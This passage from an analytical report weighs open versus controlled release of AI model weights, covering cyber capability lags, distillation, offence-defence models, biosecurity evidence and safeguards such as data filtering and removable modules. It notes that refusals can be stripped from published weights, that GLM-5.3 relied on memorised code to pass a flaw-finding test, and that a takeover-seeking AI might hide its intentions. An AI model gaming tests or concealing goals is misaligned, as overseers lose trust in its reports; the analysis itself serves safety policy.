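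Commey acknowledges that the ranking of those other benefits is the most consequential assumption. At the baseline, safeguarded open weights bring benefits worth 0.34 a year and controlled access brings 0.08. At Commey's discount rate, the difference totals about 0.74, roughly twice the one-time loss of 0.38 that the baseline assigns to irrevocably publishing weights. The widest range for that loss stops at 0.90. Someone who thinks that even a tiny added chance of a pandemic outweighs every other effect would enter a far larger number, and controlled access would come out ahead much more often. Someone who thinks a closed provider can protect privacy just as well would assign smaller benefits to open weights, with a similar result.

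Commey proves one result that depends less on particular numbers. In a simplified version where harm is proportional to capability, faster attackers always strengthen the case for open release over controlled access. Open release may become the better policy above some speed, but severe opportunistic misuse can make controlled access better however fast the sophisticated attackers are. The argument that attackers "will get it anyway" therefore supports release, but it can't settle the matter when it applies to only some of them.

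A private company may choose differently from someone who weighs everybody's interests. Commey notes that controlled access protects subscription income whether or not it makes anyone safer. A company can also publish too much if openness wins it customers or undercuts a rival while misuse harms other people.

### How far open models trail closed ones

The best available evidence on substitutes is how long open models take to match the abilities of closed ones. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* uses two kinds of test to estimate this lag at four to seven months for cyber ability.

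The shorter figure comes from 70 separate tasks, such as finding a flaw or working out what a compiled program does, which range from beginner level to work for experts with ten years' experience. GLM-5.2 did about as well as closed models released four months earlier. DeepSeek V4-Pro, another Chinese open model, matched one released five months earlier. The longer figure comes from simulated attacks on whole networks. In one called The Last Ones, a model must complete 32 steps across about 20 machines, which would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, released nearly seven months before it. AISI treats this comparison as weaker evidence because it has only a few such simulations, and they have no people or software defending the network.

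The open models were also cheaper to use. At advertised prices, a long run on a simulated network cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. On tasks that both models in a pair always solved, Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task compared with $6.12 for GLM-5.2, and Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 compared with $0.28 for DeepSeek V4-Pro. Real costs may differ because AISI did not run the open models through their developers' own services. The prices also leave out the attacker's time and everything else an attack needs. Even so, an attacker who pays about a dollar a run for DeepSeek V4-Pro can afford many failed runs.

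Other measurements give similar lags. The Decoder reports that Lyptus Research, using 291 tasks in offensive security, found open models about 5.7 months behind closed ones. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reports that GLM-5.3 matches the scores that the best closed models achieved six to seven months earlier on an index compiled by the research group Epoch AI. This usefully corrects Z.ai's own results, in which GLM-5.3 slightly outscored Mythos 5 on one benchmark. Epoch AI puts the average lag in general ability since January 2026 at four months, so a developer cannot assume that the lag for one skill holds for another.

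How far Kimi K3 lags behind the best closed models depends heavily on what counts as catching up. In the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in The Last Ones, against 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. It finished the whole attack in one of ten attempts. Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, in April, so K3 is about three months behind by that measure. But the strongest closed models finished in six or seven of ten attempts. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* gives K3's score on a test of writing exploits as 32.2% and the leading American models' average as 76.2%. The three-month lag is the relevant one for an attacker who can try repeatedly without being noticed, but an attacker who will be caught after a single failure needs a reliable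 model.

More recent tests have had mixed results. *Modelele AI chinezești aproape gratuite rivalizează cu cele americane de top*, a Mediafax article that draws on a WIRED report, describes tests in which the company Vals had models break into simulated company networks. An open DeepSeek model achieved 73% of the objectives, and OpenAI's restricted GPT-6 Sol Daybreak achieved about 81%. The gap was wider in the harder of the two scenarios, which required moving from one company's network into another's. There, the DeepSeek model achieved 21 of 31 objectives and OpenAI's achieved 27. An attempt cost $2 to $3 with the DeepSeek model and $17 to $46 with OpenAI's.

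On 1 December, however, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that two closed models had solved its hardest simulated network in every completed run. The network has stronger security than The Last Ones and no deliberately planted way in. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier closed model, had failed every time. A test that both open and closed models find fairly easy will show a small gap between them, so the Vals results may be a poor guide to attacks on well-defended networks.

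### Theft and distillation

One way to get a substitute for a withheld model is to wait for somebody to publish a comparable one. Commey also lists developing one independently, stealing or leaking the weights, buying access to a hosted model through intermediaries, and distillation.

A thief gets the original model, with all its abilities and without the provider's filters or monitoring. The thief must first break into the developer's network or recruit an insider, then copy files that can exceed a terabyte without being noticed. Running the largest models also takes a cluster of specialised chips. These requirements favour states and very rich criminal groups. No theft had been publicly confirmed by the end of 2025, but this is weak reassurance because a competent thief would avoid leaving public evidence.

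A company can imitate a stronger model without its weights by distillation, which means training its own model on the stronger one's answers. The quality of the imitation depends on which questions the company asked and how good its own model already was. The provider can look for accounts that send suspiciously many requests, but the company can spread its requests over many accounts.

American officials and companies say this is already happening on a large scale. Business Standard's *Kimi K3 Sandbox Escape Reignites Open AI Models Debate* reports that Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology director, accused Moonshot AI of distilling American models to build K3, and of training it on Nvidia chips that American rules barred from export to China. Moonshot had not responded. Anthropic has accused Moonshot, DeepSeek, MiniMax and Alibaba's Qwen team of running similar campaigns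 against Claude. Both accusers compete with the accused, and outsiders cannot easily check their claims. If the claims are correct, some of the substitutes that make American withholding less effective were distilled from hosted American models.

Developers can slow distillation by limiting who may use a model, because rivals need its answers to train their own. If a developer sells access to everyone, rivals can train on those answers even if the weights stay closed. Refusals may also offer some protection, because a model that refuses to write exploits gives rivals few examples to train on. This might help explain why K3 was so much weaker at exploits than at general work. The Decoder also suggests distillation as a possible explanation for K3's gap.

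Theft and distillation also matter because they can give attackers a model that defenders lack. A state agency can steal weights or set up thousands of false accounts, but a hospital cannot do either. When Z.ai publishes a model, attackers and defenders can download it on the same day, so foreign releases put attackers ahead only if they put the model to use faster. Commey assumes that the two groups get their substitutes independently, which rules out a single release that supplies both. The formula for what one group gains still holds, since it applies to each group separately, but the simulation may exaggerate how often only one side has a substitute.

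Government policy also changes how long people wait for a substitute. Commey observes that American chip controls may slow the training of future Chinese models but cannot stop a Chinese company from publishing one it has already trained. According to The Indian Express, China proposed its own export controls in October, which would ban exports of technology for generating malware with AI and restrict tools that use AI to find vulnerabilities. If the final rules covered model weights, both attackers and defenders outside China would wait longer for their next substitute.

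### Why a lag between models is not an attacker's delay

AISI's lag measures how long ago a closed model of similar ability came out, and an actual attacker may wait much less or much more. If attackers' average wait equalled the lag of four to seven months, their rate in the formula would be between 1.7 and 3, and release would add 5% to 18% of the model's usefulness to them by the end of a year. With Commey's baseline rate of 0.95, it would add 39%.

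Many attackers don't need a model as good as the best closed one. When Mozilla repairs a flaw in Firefox, the repaired code can appear in public before the update reaches users, and an attacker can work out the flaw by studying the repair. Lee (2026), in *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, found that GLM-5.3 could turn such repairs into working exploits that needed only one click from the victim, and it did so for six Firefox releases at about $1,000 each. GLM-5.3 is months behind the leading closed models but already adequate for this job, so withholding a stronger model does not delay an attacker who wants to do it.

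Some attackers need far longer to prepare than it takes for a comparable open model to appear. They have to find hardware or a hosting provider that will tolerate them, learn to run the model, choose a target and get into its network. A novice who wants to make a pathogen also needs a laboratory. These attackers may only begin preparing once a capable open model arrives. An organised group that already has the staff and servers might be using the same model within a day of its release.

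The measured lag also describes only past models. GLM-5.2 matched closed models from the winter, before Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 brought some of the largest jumps AISI had measured. AISI cautions that its result does not predict whether open models will reproduce those jumps. The result also does not show when an open model will solve the network that GPT-6 Astra solved. Developers may also use a model internally for months before they release it. During that time a thief could take the weights, but a distiller would have nothing to copy.

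Commey lists six quantities that developers need to know when deciding on a release and that nobody has measured. They include the time sophisticated attackers take to get an adequate substitute by any route, the number of attackers who would act only if access were easy, and the time defenders take to turn access into working protection. Benchmarks measure none of these directly. Commey proposes that developers at least write down their estimates for each group and review them when a new foreign model appears, running costs fall sharply, or promised repairs fail to arrive.

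Defenders have delays of their own, some of them legal. A bank or government agency whose rules forbid Chinese software has to wait for an American or European model of similar ability, even though the Chinese one is free to download and a criminal can run it on the day it appears.

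## Do attackers or defenders gain more from the same model?

In Commey's formula, a model's usefulness to each side is an input. Researchers discuss that difference as the offence-defence balance, the relative ease of attacking and defending. The term comes from the study of war, where it first described how hard it was to seize territory, but people in computer security use it more loosely. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) lists several meanings, including how much damage attacks do, how difficult they are, and how likely they are to lead to conflict. A new model can move these in different directions, for example by making attacks more frequent while faster repairs keep total damage down.

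### What makes publication useful to defenders

Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) asked in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* whether publishing AI research helps people who want to misuse it more than it helps people who want to stop them. They wrote after the dispute over GPT-2, in which OpenAI and its critics both borrowed arguments from computer security.

Attackers gain little from a publication if they would have learned the same thing anyway or cannot use it. Those who gain most are skilled enough to apply the knowledge but not to discover it, a range Shevlane and Dafoe call a "Goldilocks zone". For a model's weights, the zone contains everyone who can run the model but could not afford to train one. It grows as models improve, because users need less skill when the model can do more for them.

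What defenders gain depends on the same two things, and also on how many people will work on a solution, whether a good one exists and how much it costs to spread. All of these favour defenders in software, where a programmer can often write a patch within weeks, the patch closes the flaw completely, and automatic updates deliver it. Flaws in locks are harder to fix. In 2003 a researcher published a way to work out a building's master key from an ordinary key, and the only complete remedy was to replace the system in each building. For some viruses there may be no remedy to spread, since decades of work have produced no vaccine against HIV. Some knowledge of how to attack is also less useful for defence, as with the design of a uranium centrifuge, which does not help anyone build a better bunker.

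Shevlane and Dafoe reject a common reason for publishing, which is that another group will soon release the same thing. They want researchers to ask what decision they would like the whole field to make. This test is stricter than asking how much risk one release adds, and it avoids overlooking the combined risk of many small increases.

They tentatively concluded that publishing AI research would reduce security in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than publishing software flaws does. Their main worry was AI that imitates people. Criminals had already faked a chief executive's voice on the telephone, and no patch can stop people trusting a familiar voice. Software flaws are much easier to repair, so their conclusion may be too gloomy for models that find them. But publishing such a model still differs from publishing a flaw, because a flaw report identifies what to repair,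 whereas maintainers with a new model must use it to find the flaws and then repair them before attackers exploit them.

### Better tools for both sides

If the same model makes both sides better at finding flaws, it may seem that the effects should cancel out. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, show that they need not. Suppose a system contains *N* unknown flaws. An attacker finds *A* of them and the defender finds *D*, and the defender repairs every flaw it finds. If the two searches are independent, the attacker can expect to be left with

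*A* × (*N* − *D*) / *N*

flaws that the defender has missed, known as zero-days.

Suppose there are 100 flaws and each side finds 10 at random. On average, the attacker finds 9 that the defender missed. If better tools let each side find 50, that number rises to 25. At 90 each it falls back to 9, and at 100 it is zero. Equal improvements therefore help the attacker at first and the defender later. Garfinkel and Dafoe found the same pattern in a simple model of a land invasion. A small defending army leaves gaps in its line where the invader can concentrate, but a large enough one covers the whole front.

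Nobody knows where most software lies on this curve. The thousands of serious flaws that Project Glasswing's partners found suggest that much of it was still on the part that favours attackers. The turn may come sooner if both sides find the same flaws, because a flaw the defender also finds is no use to the attacker. Garfinkel and Dafoe expected that highly optimised tools might have this effect, and two people who run the same downloaded model over the same code will probably get more similar results than two experts would. This is an argument for giving defenders whatever attackers have. But the turn may never come if programmers add flaws faster than anyone can find them.

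The model also assumes that the defender makes an effort. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025), which concerns organisations with outdated security, points out that the later, safer part of the curve is irrelevant to a company that does not invest in defence. If only the attacker improves, the attacker gains. The formula also counts a flaw as harmless as soon as the defender finds it, although in practice the defender still has to fix it.

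### A working exploit and an installed repair

An attacker has to find a flaw, write an exploit that works, and use it. A defender has to find the flaw, write a patch, test that it breaks nothing else, ship it, and wait for users to install it. Once the patch ships, attackers can study it to find the flaw instead of searching for it themselves. Mistakes can also do more damage on the defender's side, since a faulty patch can shut down a hospital's computers, while a failed exploit may waste only an afternoon of the attacker's time.

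*The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) models these two sequences as a game between an AI lab, a defender and an attacker. The lab moves first by choosing a window, the number of weeks that only the defender has its new model. A window of zero is an ordinary public release. The lab can also withhold the model from both sides for the whole game.

The defender and the attacker then compete for 48 weeks over one, two or three flaws. Each can attempt one step a week, and the chance of success depends on which model that player has. Once the defender ships a patch, the share of protected systems rises steadily to 100% over nine weeks. An attacker with a working exploit can use it every week. With each use, the defender loses and the attacker gains one point multiplied by the share of systems still unpatched.

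Landolt and colleagues solve the game backwards from the last week to find the best play for both sides, and repeat this for every possible window. The lab's score is the defender's welfare minus a penalty for each week of delay, so a longer window is worthwhile only if it prevents enough damage to offset the added penalty.

Few of the inputs are measurements. The nine weeks come from an industry report, which put the average time to fix a known flaw in the software sector at about 63 days. The success rates come from GPT-5.1, which played a panel of five experts, including a malware analyst and a compliance officer. The panel read benchmark results and the developers' own reports, then estimated each of five AI models' chance of completing each step within a week. It gave GPT-4o a 4% chance of completing an exploit and a 9% chance of completing a patch, and gave Claude Mythos Preview 26%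 and 31%. Landolt and colleagues chose the penalty for delay themselves.

### What a head start changes

When both sides had the same model, attack frequency rose from 0.27 with GPT-4o to 0.34 with Mythos Preview. The defender's welfare hardly changed, from −13.79 to −13.22. A loss of one point is a week of attacks on an unpatched flaw. Landolt and colleagues call this a Red Queen's race, after the character in *Through the Looking-Glass* who has to run to stay in the same place.

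They then let the lab give the defender Mythos Preview while the attacker still had its predecessor, Claude Opus 4.6. With two flaws, the best window was 24 weeks. Attack frequency fell from 0.34 to about 0.27, and the defender's welfare rose by 3.48 points, while the lab lost 1.2 points because of the delay. Keeping the attacker one generation behind throughout would have gained the defender only about a quarter of a point more.

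The panel's estimates show where the benefit comes from. The average wait for a step is 1 divided by its weekly chance of success, which gives these averages for a single flaw if each side works on nothing else:

| Models in use | Weeks until the attacker has an exploit | Weeks until the defender ships a patch |
|---|---|---|
| Both have GPT-4o | 39.3 | 34.7 |
| Both have Opus 4.6 | 11.7 | 13.2 |
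| Both have Mythos Preview | 7.1 | 10.2 |
| Defender has Mythos Preview, attacker has Opus 4.6 | 11.7 | 10.2 |

If both sides have Mythos Preview, the attacker is ready three weeks before the patch ships. If only the defender has it, the patch ships a week and a half before the attacker is ready. Users then need up to nine more weeks to install the patch, so the head start reduces the damage but does not prevent it.

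Landolt and colleagues attribute the attacker's advantage to the defender's longer list of steps. The GPT-4o row complicates this explanation, because the defender had the same list there and still shipped first on average. The order changed because the panel judged that models had improved more at attack. Between GPT-4o and Mythos Preview, the weekly chance of writing an exploit rose 6.5-fold, and the chance of writing a patch rose 3.4-fold. A future model that mainly sped up patching and testing could reverse the order again. In this game, equal access is therefore bad for defenders when models improve faster at writing exploits than at making repairs, but not in every case.

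### How much to rely on the 168 days

Landolt and colleagues tested their result by drawing 150 random sets of rates for each new model, within the range of the panel's disagreement. Some head start was the best policy in 80% to 95% of draws, depending on the model, with Mythos Preview at 95%. This suggests that small errors in the rates would usually not change the result. The test cannot detect an error shared by all five experts, which is a serious possibility because one language model played all of them.

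The length of the window is much less certain than the case for having one. If the calculation assumes one flaw instead of two, the best window for Mythos Preview is 12 weeks. The best length also depends on the penalty for delay. Landolt and colleagues first searched for the range of penalties that make an intermediate window best, then picked a value from it. They acknowledge that the result identifies a good strategy rather than a precise duration. Real defenders face thousands of flaws at once, far more than the three the calculation can handle.

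The assumption most likely to fail is that the attacker has no substitute for the new model during the window. At Commey's baseline rate, a sophisticated attacker would have about a 35% chance of getting one within 168 days. A window of that length starting with Project Glasswing's launch on 7 April 2026 would have ended on 22 September. For some attackers, the head start would have ended sooner, because by early September anyone could download GLM-5.3, which rivalled Mythos 5 at finding flaws, though not at exploiting them.

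The game also has only one defender, who gets the model on the first day. Project Glasswing started with about 50 organisations, and others had to wait for repairs. Nine weeks to full protection is also optimistic, because 63 days is an average and some owners take far longer. Other simplifications are pessimistic. The attacker in the game bears no costs and so attacks more than a real one would. The public version of the model in the game has no safeguards, whereas Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released 63 days after Glasswing began, had filters.

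Two findings are useful whatever the right window is. First, the defender's results depended most on how quickly it could write and test patches, so a lab that wants to help defenders could improve those abilities first. Second, if everyone installed patches within about two weeks instead of nine, attackers in the game would no longer gain anything by studying the patches. Software companies and their customers could work on faster installation without waiting for anyone's release decision.

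### Biology: a slower defence

Human bodies can't be updated automatically the way software can. Amodei's January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology* argues that biology favours the attacker because a contagious agent spreads on its own, while people have to organise detection, vaccination and treatment for huge populations. Unless they respond extremely fast, most of the harm happens before the response. He imagines an AI guiding an unskilled person through preparing an attack over weeks or months. In his July post for Anthropic, he estimated that the defence would take several years even in the best case.

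AI can shorten both timetables, but not equally. The Irish Times' *Artificial intelligence* (2026) quotes Dawn Bloxwich of Google DeepMind, who points out that the information needed for a biological weapon also helps people make an antidote or a vaccine. But once defenders have a design, they still have to run trials, build up production and reach millions of people, and a language model speeds up those steps much less. These steps correspond to the nine weeks of installation in Landolt and colleagues' game, but they take months or years. A 168-day head start would let vaccine designers finish some designs, but would protect few people before it ended.

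Research on this balance is thin. Bengio and colleagues cite a single study, which suggests that attackers currently have the advantage in biology and that AI may increase it. *Resilient Biosecurity in the Era of AI-Enabled Bioweapons* (2025) accepts that filters will miss some dangerous designs, so it recommends speeding up the defence with a network of factories ready to make treatments in a crisis and approval procedures agreed beforehand. In November 2026 Britain announced an AI Biosecurity Lab, which will use AI to speed up work on medicines and vaccines and to prevent misuse. It will have £100 million from the government and up to £200 million from OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA*. Such projects could eventually narrow the gap, but only once the factories are built and the procedures agreed.

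### Skill, motive and the laboratory evidence

Amodei's second argument is that people with the skill to make a biological weapon usually have careers and a lot to lose, while most people who want to kill at random lack the skill or the patience. He fears that AI will supply what the second group lacks.

Several biosecurity researchers doubt that a lack of skill is what holds attackers back. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* notes that American universities award nearly 10,000 doctorates in biology and biomedicine a year, yet the deadliest biological attack in modern US history, the anthrax letters of 2001, killed five people. Steph Batalis of Georgetown University told Transformer that people who have the skills do not necessarily want to use them. She added that fewer than a couple of dozen biological attacks have ever taken place, which makes it hard to know whether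 knowledge is the real barrier. Amodei considers the shortage of motivated attackers the best objection to his view, but too weak to rely on, because a single attacker could be enough.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct evidence on skill. In the study, 153 people with little laboratory experience had eight weeks to complete tasks that together stand in for producing a virus. All could use the internet, and half could also use the best language models of mid-2025, with the filters for dangerous requests switched off. The three core tasks were completed by 5.2% of the group with AI and 6.6% of the group without it. Both groups rated YouTube the most useful resource.

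These percentages represent four and five people, so the trial could easily have missed a moderate effect. The AI group did better at four of the five individual tasks and got further in most of the intermediate steps. When Hong and colleagues combined the results, they estimated that AI made success at a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a range from about a quarter less likely to 2.6 times as likely. Anthropic's measurements from the same period, which Amodei cites, suggested that models might double or triple the chance of success in several relevant areas. The two results are compatible, but the public one is less alarming.

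It is also out of date. *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026), from the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and the research institute RAND, reviewed the participants' conversations with the models. It found that the models had often given wrong advice, so some of the failures that observers had blamed on poor manual skills were the AI's mistakes. It also found that models from 2026 are more accurate. Another SecureBio article, *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak, 2026), warns against relying on inexperience for protection, because the simplest kinds of misuse need only basic laboratory skills.

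Better advice from a model would still not prove a large real-world danger. In 2025 OpenAI's o3 beat 94% of expert virologists on a written troubleshooting test, but models of that generation made little difference to the novices in the laboratory. *AI Biosecurity Benchmarks and Real-World Risk* (Turner, 2026) examines the gap between what such tests measure and an estimate of actual risk. Most of the experts Transformer interviewed worried more about trained people than about novices. A disgruntled virologist needs less help and could do much more harm with modest assistance.

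This evidence covers only what attackers gain. The trial did not measure how much the same models speed up vaccine production or disease surveillance, so it does not show which side benefits more. David Manheim, who founded a non-profit that works on long-term risks, told Transformer that the vast majority of useful measures against biological risk have nothing to do with AI. Batalis agreed and pointed to basic gaps in preparedness. If they are right, withholding the most dangerous biological abilities harms defenders relatively little, because they mostly need things other than better models. Vaccine and drug researchers do need such models, but they can use them through a hosted service. In software, by contrast, withholding a model takes away a tool that maintainers could use the same day.

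### Can stronger closed models restrain weaker open ones?

If the best models stay closed, defenders with access to them will always have better models than attackers using open ones. Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, therefore thinks aligned closed models would limit the threat of a takeover by open ones. He expects defenders to have the advantage even after the six months of warning provided by closed models run out.

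His argument is about AI that turns against people, and he does not extend it to criminals. For hacking and bioterrorism he relies instead on the ban he expects after a first small disaster. Criminals are less patient than an AI planning a takeover, which would hide its intentions until it was ready and so might cause no early disaster to prompt a ban.

Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the forecasters behind the scenario *AI 2027*, extends the argument to terrorism. *AI Researchers and Executives Continue to Underestimate the Near-Future Risks* quotes him suggesting that a small lab might publish a dangerous model in 2028, about a year after the leading labs had built an equally capable one. By then, he thinks, an "army of superintelligences" would probably discover any group using the model to build a biological weapon, and would know how to limit the damage if one got through. The February post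 objects that models are already beginning to help with biological weapons, before the superintelligences meant to guard against them exist.

A stronger model can protect software users without monitoring anyone. Suppose it finds every flaw that a weaker model would find. If its owner searches a program first and users install the repairs, the weaker model will have no flaws left to find there. Here the overlap in discoveries that Garfinkel and Dafoe describe favours the defender. The protection fails if users don't get the repairs, as GLM-5.3's exploits for unpatched copies of Firefox show.

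A better model helps defenders less where defence depends on something other than intelligence. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) gives the example of a very capable protein model that still cannot easily find cures for toxic agents designed with a somewhat weaker one. It adds that the advantage of having a better model may also vanish as models approach the limit of what is possible at a task. The outcome then depends on whether the task itself favours attack or defence. Defenders of a small, well-maintained program could benefit, since both sides would find every flaw and the owner would repair them all. If a virus had no effective treatment, the attacker would keep the advantage permanently.

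The lead also goes only to defenders who can use the closed model, and the June order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5 showed that they can lose access within a day.

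## Which safeguards survive once weights are public?

How much attackers gain from a published model also depends on which of its safeguards still work on their own machines. Safeguards can be built into the training data, the trained weights, the software around the model, or the provider's account controls.

| Where it acts | Example | After publication |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Leaving out papers on making viruses more contagious | Lasts, because the model never learned the material, although somebody can teach or supply it later |
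| Trained weights | Refusing to help with a cyberattack | Comes with the download, but users can remove it |
| Surrounding software | Filters on requests and answers | Works only if whoever runs the model chooses to use it |
| Account controls | Identity checks, usage logs, bans | The developer loses them, though a hosting company can set its own |

People can strip trained refusals from published weights quickly and cheaply, as the UK AI Security Institute's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* warned in August 2025. Tse and colleagues note that further training on harmless data can also weaken refusals accidentally, so a company that adapts an open model for its customer-service desk should test the refusals again afterwards.

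Developers can hide identifying marks in the weights to help investigators trace an altered copy to the original, which partly makes up for the lost usage logs. The UK AI Security Institute compares the technique to fingerprinting in criminal forensics. The marks may be useful after an attack, but they do not stop anyone from using the model, and people can get round them with some effort.

### Filtering the training data

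Training a model to refuse dangerous requests leaves the dangerous knowledge in the model, but if the developer removes dangerous documents before training, the model never learns what they contain. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested how well such filtering protects models with open weights. They trained several 6.9-billion-parameter language models from scratch on 550 billion tokens (words or parts of words). One model got unfiltered text, while others got text with most of the material on dual-use biology removed.

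The filter had two stages. A keyword search flagged documents containing at least two terms from a list of biological words, and more than 90% of documents passed without further checks. The second stage used a small language model, trained partly on examples labelled by experts, to select which flagged documents to remove. The strictest version skipped this stage and removed every flagged document, about 8% of the documents in the main training data. The two-stage filter used less than 1% as much computing power as training.

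O'Brien and colleagues measured the effect of filtering with a public multiple-choice test of knowledge that is related to biological weapons but harmless in itself. They had trained the unfiltered model until it answered half the questions correctly, whereas guessing would get a quarter right. Filtering kept this knowledge out about as well as the best safeguards that developers add after training, and the filtered models did no worse at unrelated tasks. The main difference was that the filtered models were harder to teach the missing knowledge. They showed substantial resistance through 10,000 training steps and 300 million tokens of related text, more than ten times as much as models with the later safeguards could withstand.

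This is good evidence that filtering would withstand an attacker with a modest budget. It is weaker evidence about a well-funded attacker, who could train for much longer, because 300 million tokens is only about 0.05% of the models' original training text. The models were also small. Kimi K3 has about 400 times as many parameters, and a much more capable model may work out some of what its developer filtered out.

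A filtered model can also use dangerous information that somebody gives it, for example through a search tool. Filtering therefore does most to stop people who would not know what to look for. O'Brien and colleagues added circuit breaking, which trains a model so that harmful text disrupts its internal processing. The two defences complemented each other because filtering limits the dangerous information a model learns, while circuit breaking makes supplied information harder to use. But no defence they tested withstood an attacker who both retrained the model and gave it the missing information.

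### Why filtering suits biology better than coding

Most office work requires little knowledge of virology, so removing that knowledge from a model barely affects most users. Computer security is harder to separate from a model's other skills, because many of the skills needed to find flaws in code are also needed to understand and repair it.

Moonshot AI's experience with Kimi K3.1 Pro suggests that filtering training data may do little to limit a model's hacking ability. The company removed cyber-related data from the model's training, but on Moonshot's own hacking test the model scored less than ten percentage points below a similar version without these measures.

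Another difficulty appeared when Irregular, an AI security research company, asked Z.ai's GLM-5.3 to find flaws that testers had planted in open-source code. According to Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026), code that the model reconstructed from memory contributed to roughly 80% of the successful runs that Irregular examined. To remove that advantage, a developer would have to filter out the open-source code itself, which also teaches the model to program. Because of this recall, such tests may also exaggerate how well a model finds flaws in code it has never seen.

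### Protecting the weights after training

A developer that has already trained its model on dangerous material can try to remove that knowledge afterwards, which researchers call unlearning. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) reports that current unlearning methods fail after brief retraining, and suggests that the way models organise their knowledge makes such precise removal difficult. Unlearning often suppresses the knowledge without removing it.

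Tamper-resistant training tries to embed a safeguard so deeply that removing it would take nearly as much work as training the model again. Tse and colleagues cite the *International AI Safety Report*'s judgement that the approach is promising but has so far been hard to make robust. They also warn that the usual tests can make such safeguards look more durable than they are. A safeguard that survives its designer's attacks may fail against one the designer did not think of, and a developer cannot repair copies already downloaded.

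Some researchers want to encrypt a model's parameters so that it runs only on approved hardware. Tse and colleagues consider the idea promising in principle, but nobody has shown that it works for the largest models. It would also take away some of what people value in open weights, since somebody would have to approve the hardware.

### Models with removable parts

Filtering withholds knowledge from everyone, including vaccine researchers. To serve them as well, a developer would have to train a second model, which is extremely expensive at the frontier. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) describes a cheaper method called GRAM (Gradient-Routed Auxiliary Modules), developed at the technology company AE Studio in collaboration with Anthropic.

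GRAM adds a small group of extra neurons, called a module, to every layer of a model for each dangerous subject. When the model trains on virology, it uses both its general weights and its virology module to predict the next word, but training updates the module more often than the general weights and sometimes freezes the general weights altogether. Knowledge of virology therefore collects in the module, which the developer can later delete. During training on ordinary text, GRAM occasionally switches on a module at random, so that the model's general performance does not depend on which modules are present.

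In the most realistic experiment, Roland and colleagues trained models with 800 million parameters on 16 billion tokens of general text, code and scientific papers, plus about 40 million tokens on each of four subjects: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a specialised kind of programming. Deleting a subject's module removed knowledge of that subject nearly as well as never training on it, and general performance stayed close to that of a model trained on everything. When the team retrained the model on malicious data, the deleted knowledge stayed out about as well as it does with filtering. A model that had undergone unlearning recovered nearly all of its lost ability.

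A simpler method did about as well in this experiment. The developer trains a model on filtered data, then teaches the dangerous subjects to a small, removable add-on. GRAM did better when a user needed several subjects at once and when half of the training data had no labels. A filter lets unlabelled virology papers into the general weights, whereas GRAM still directs much of their content into the right module. This could be GRAM's main advantage in practice, because nobody can correctly label every document in a frontier model's training data.

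With either method, a developer could publish the weights without the virology part and host the complete model for vetted laboratories. The developer would have to delete that part from the published files, because anyone who downloaded a module that was only switched off could switch it back on. This form of tiered release would be another option between publishing everything and publishing nothing.

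It is not yet clear that GRAM would make a large model safe to publish. Roland and colleagues measured ability by how long an ordinary model had to train to predict text equally well, so a score of 0.5 means that the model is as good as an ordinary one halfway through its training. They tested seven model sizes, from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, and found that deleting the virology module set larger models back further on this scale. But the larger models were still better at virology than the smaller ones after the deletion. An attacker can use whatever ability remains, however much was lost, so a large enough model might be dangerous even without its module.

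The tests also covered only text prediction, and Roland and colleagues have not yet worked out how to turn such a model into an assistant that follows instructions. Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* adds that some dual-use abilities may be too entangled with general knowledge for any method to separate. Anthropic has not used GRAM in any Claude model it offers and is not sure it ever will.

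### Testing the worst case before release

If users can remove a model's refusals, tests of the model as released reveal only part of the risk. In 2025, before publishing the weights of its gpt-oss models, OpenAI therefore trained versions of the model for biological and cyber misuse, as a hostile team might. Tse and colleagues describe how, in this kind of test, the developer then compares the altered versions with existing open and closed models to estimate how much risk the release would add.

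The result depends on the skill of the team that attacks the model. Later attackers will have better tools and as much time as they want, so a developer should treat its own best attempt as a low estimate of what they could achieve. Further training produced a jump in exploit scores from GLM-5.2 to GLM-5.3 within two months, which shows how much a model can improve. Z.ai had its own data and staff, but a few other organisations have comparable resources.

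In its August 2025 guidance, the UK AI Security Institute called worst-case testing a crucial step for open-weight releases. It ranked audits with full access to the weights and filtering of training data as the two most important techniques available. Tse and colleagues now also treat worst-case testing as necessary. Outside evaluations have not always included it. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) tested the model with its trained refusals in place, and CAISI describes the refusal results as a lower bound on how easily people could misuse the model. Irregular also tested GLM-5.3 as Z.ai had released it.

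### What GLM-5.2 refused

In 2026, the safety non-profit SaferAI found GLM-5.2 only a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 on cyber and biology tasks. The model refused none of SaferAI's offensive cyber or dual-use biology tasks, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, which cites a TechCrunch report on the evaluation. An attacker would not have needed to remove any safeguards to get help with those tasks.

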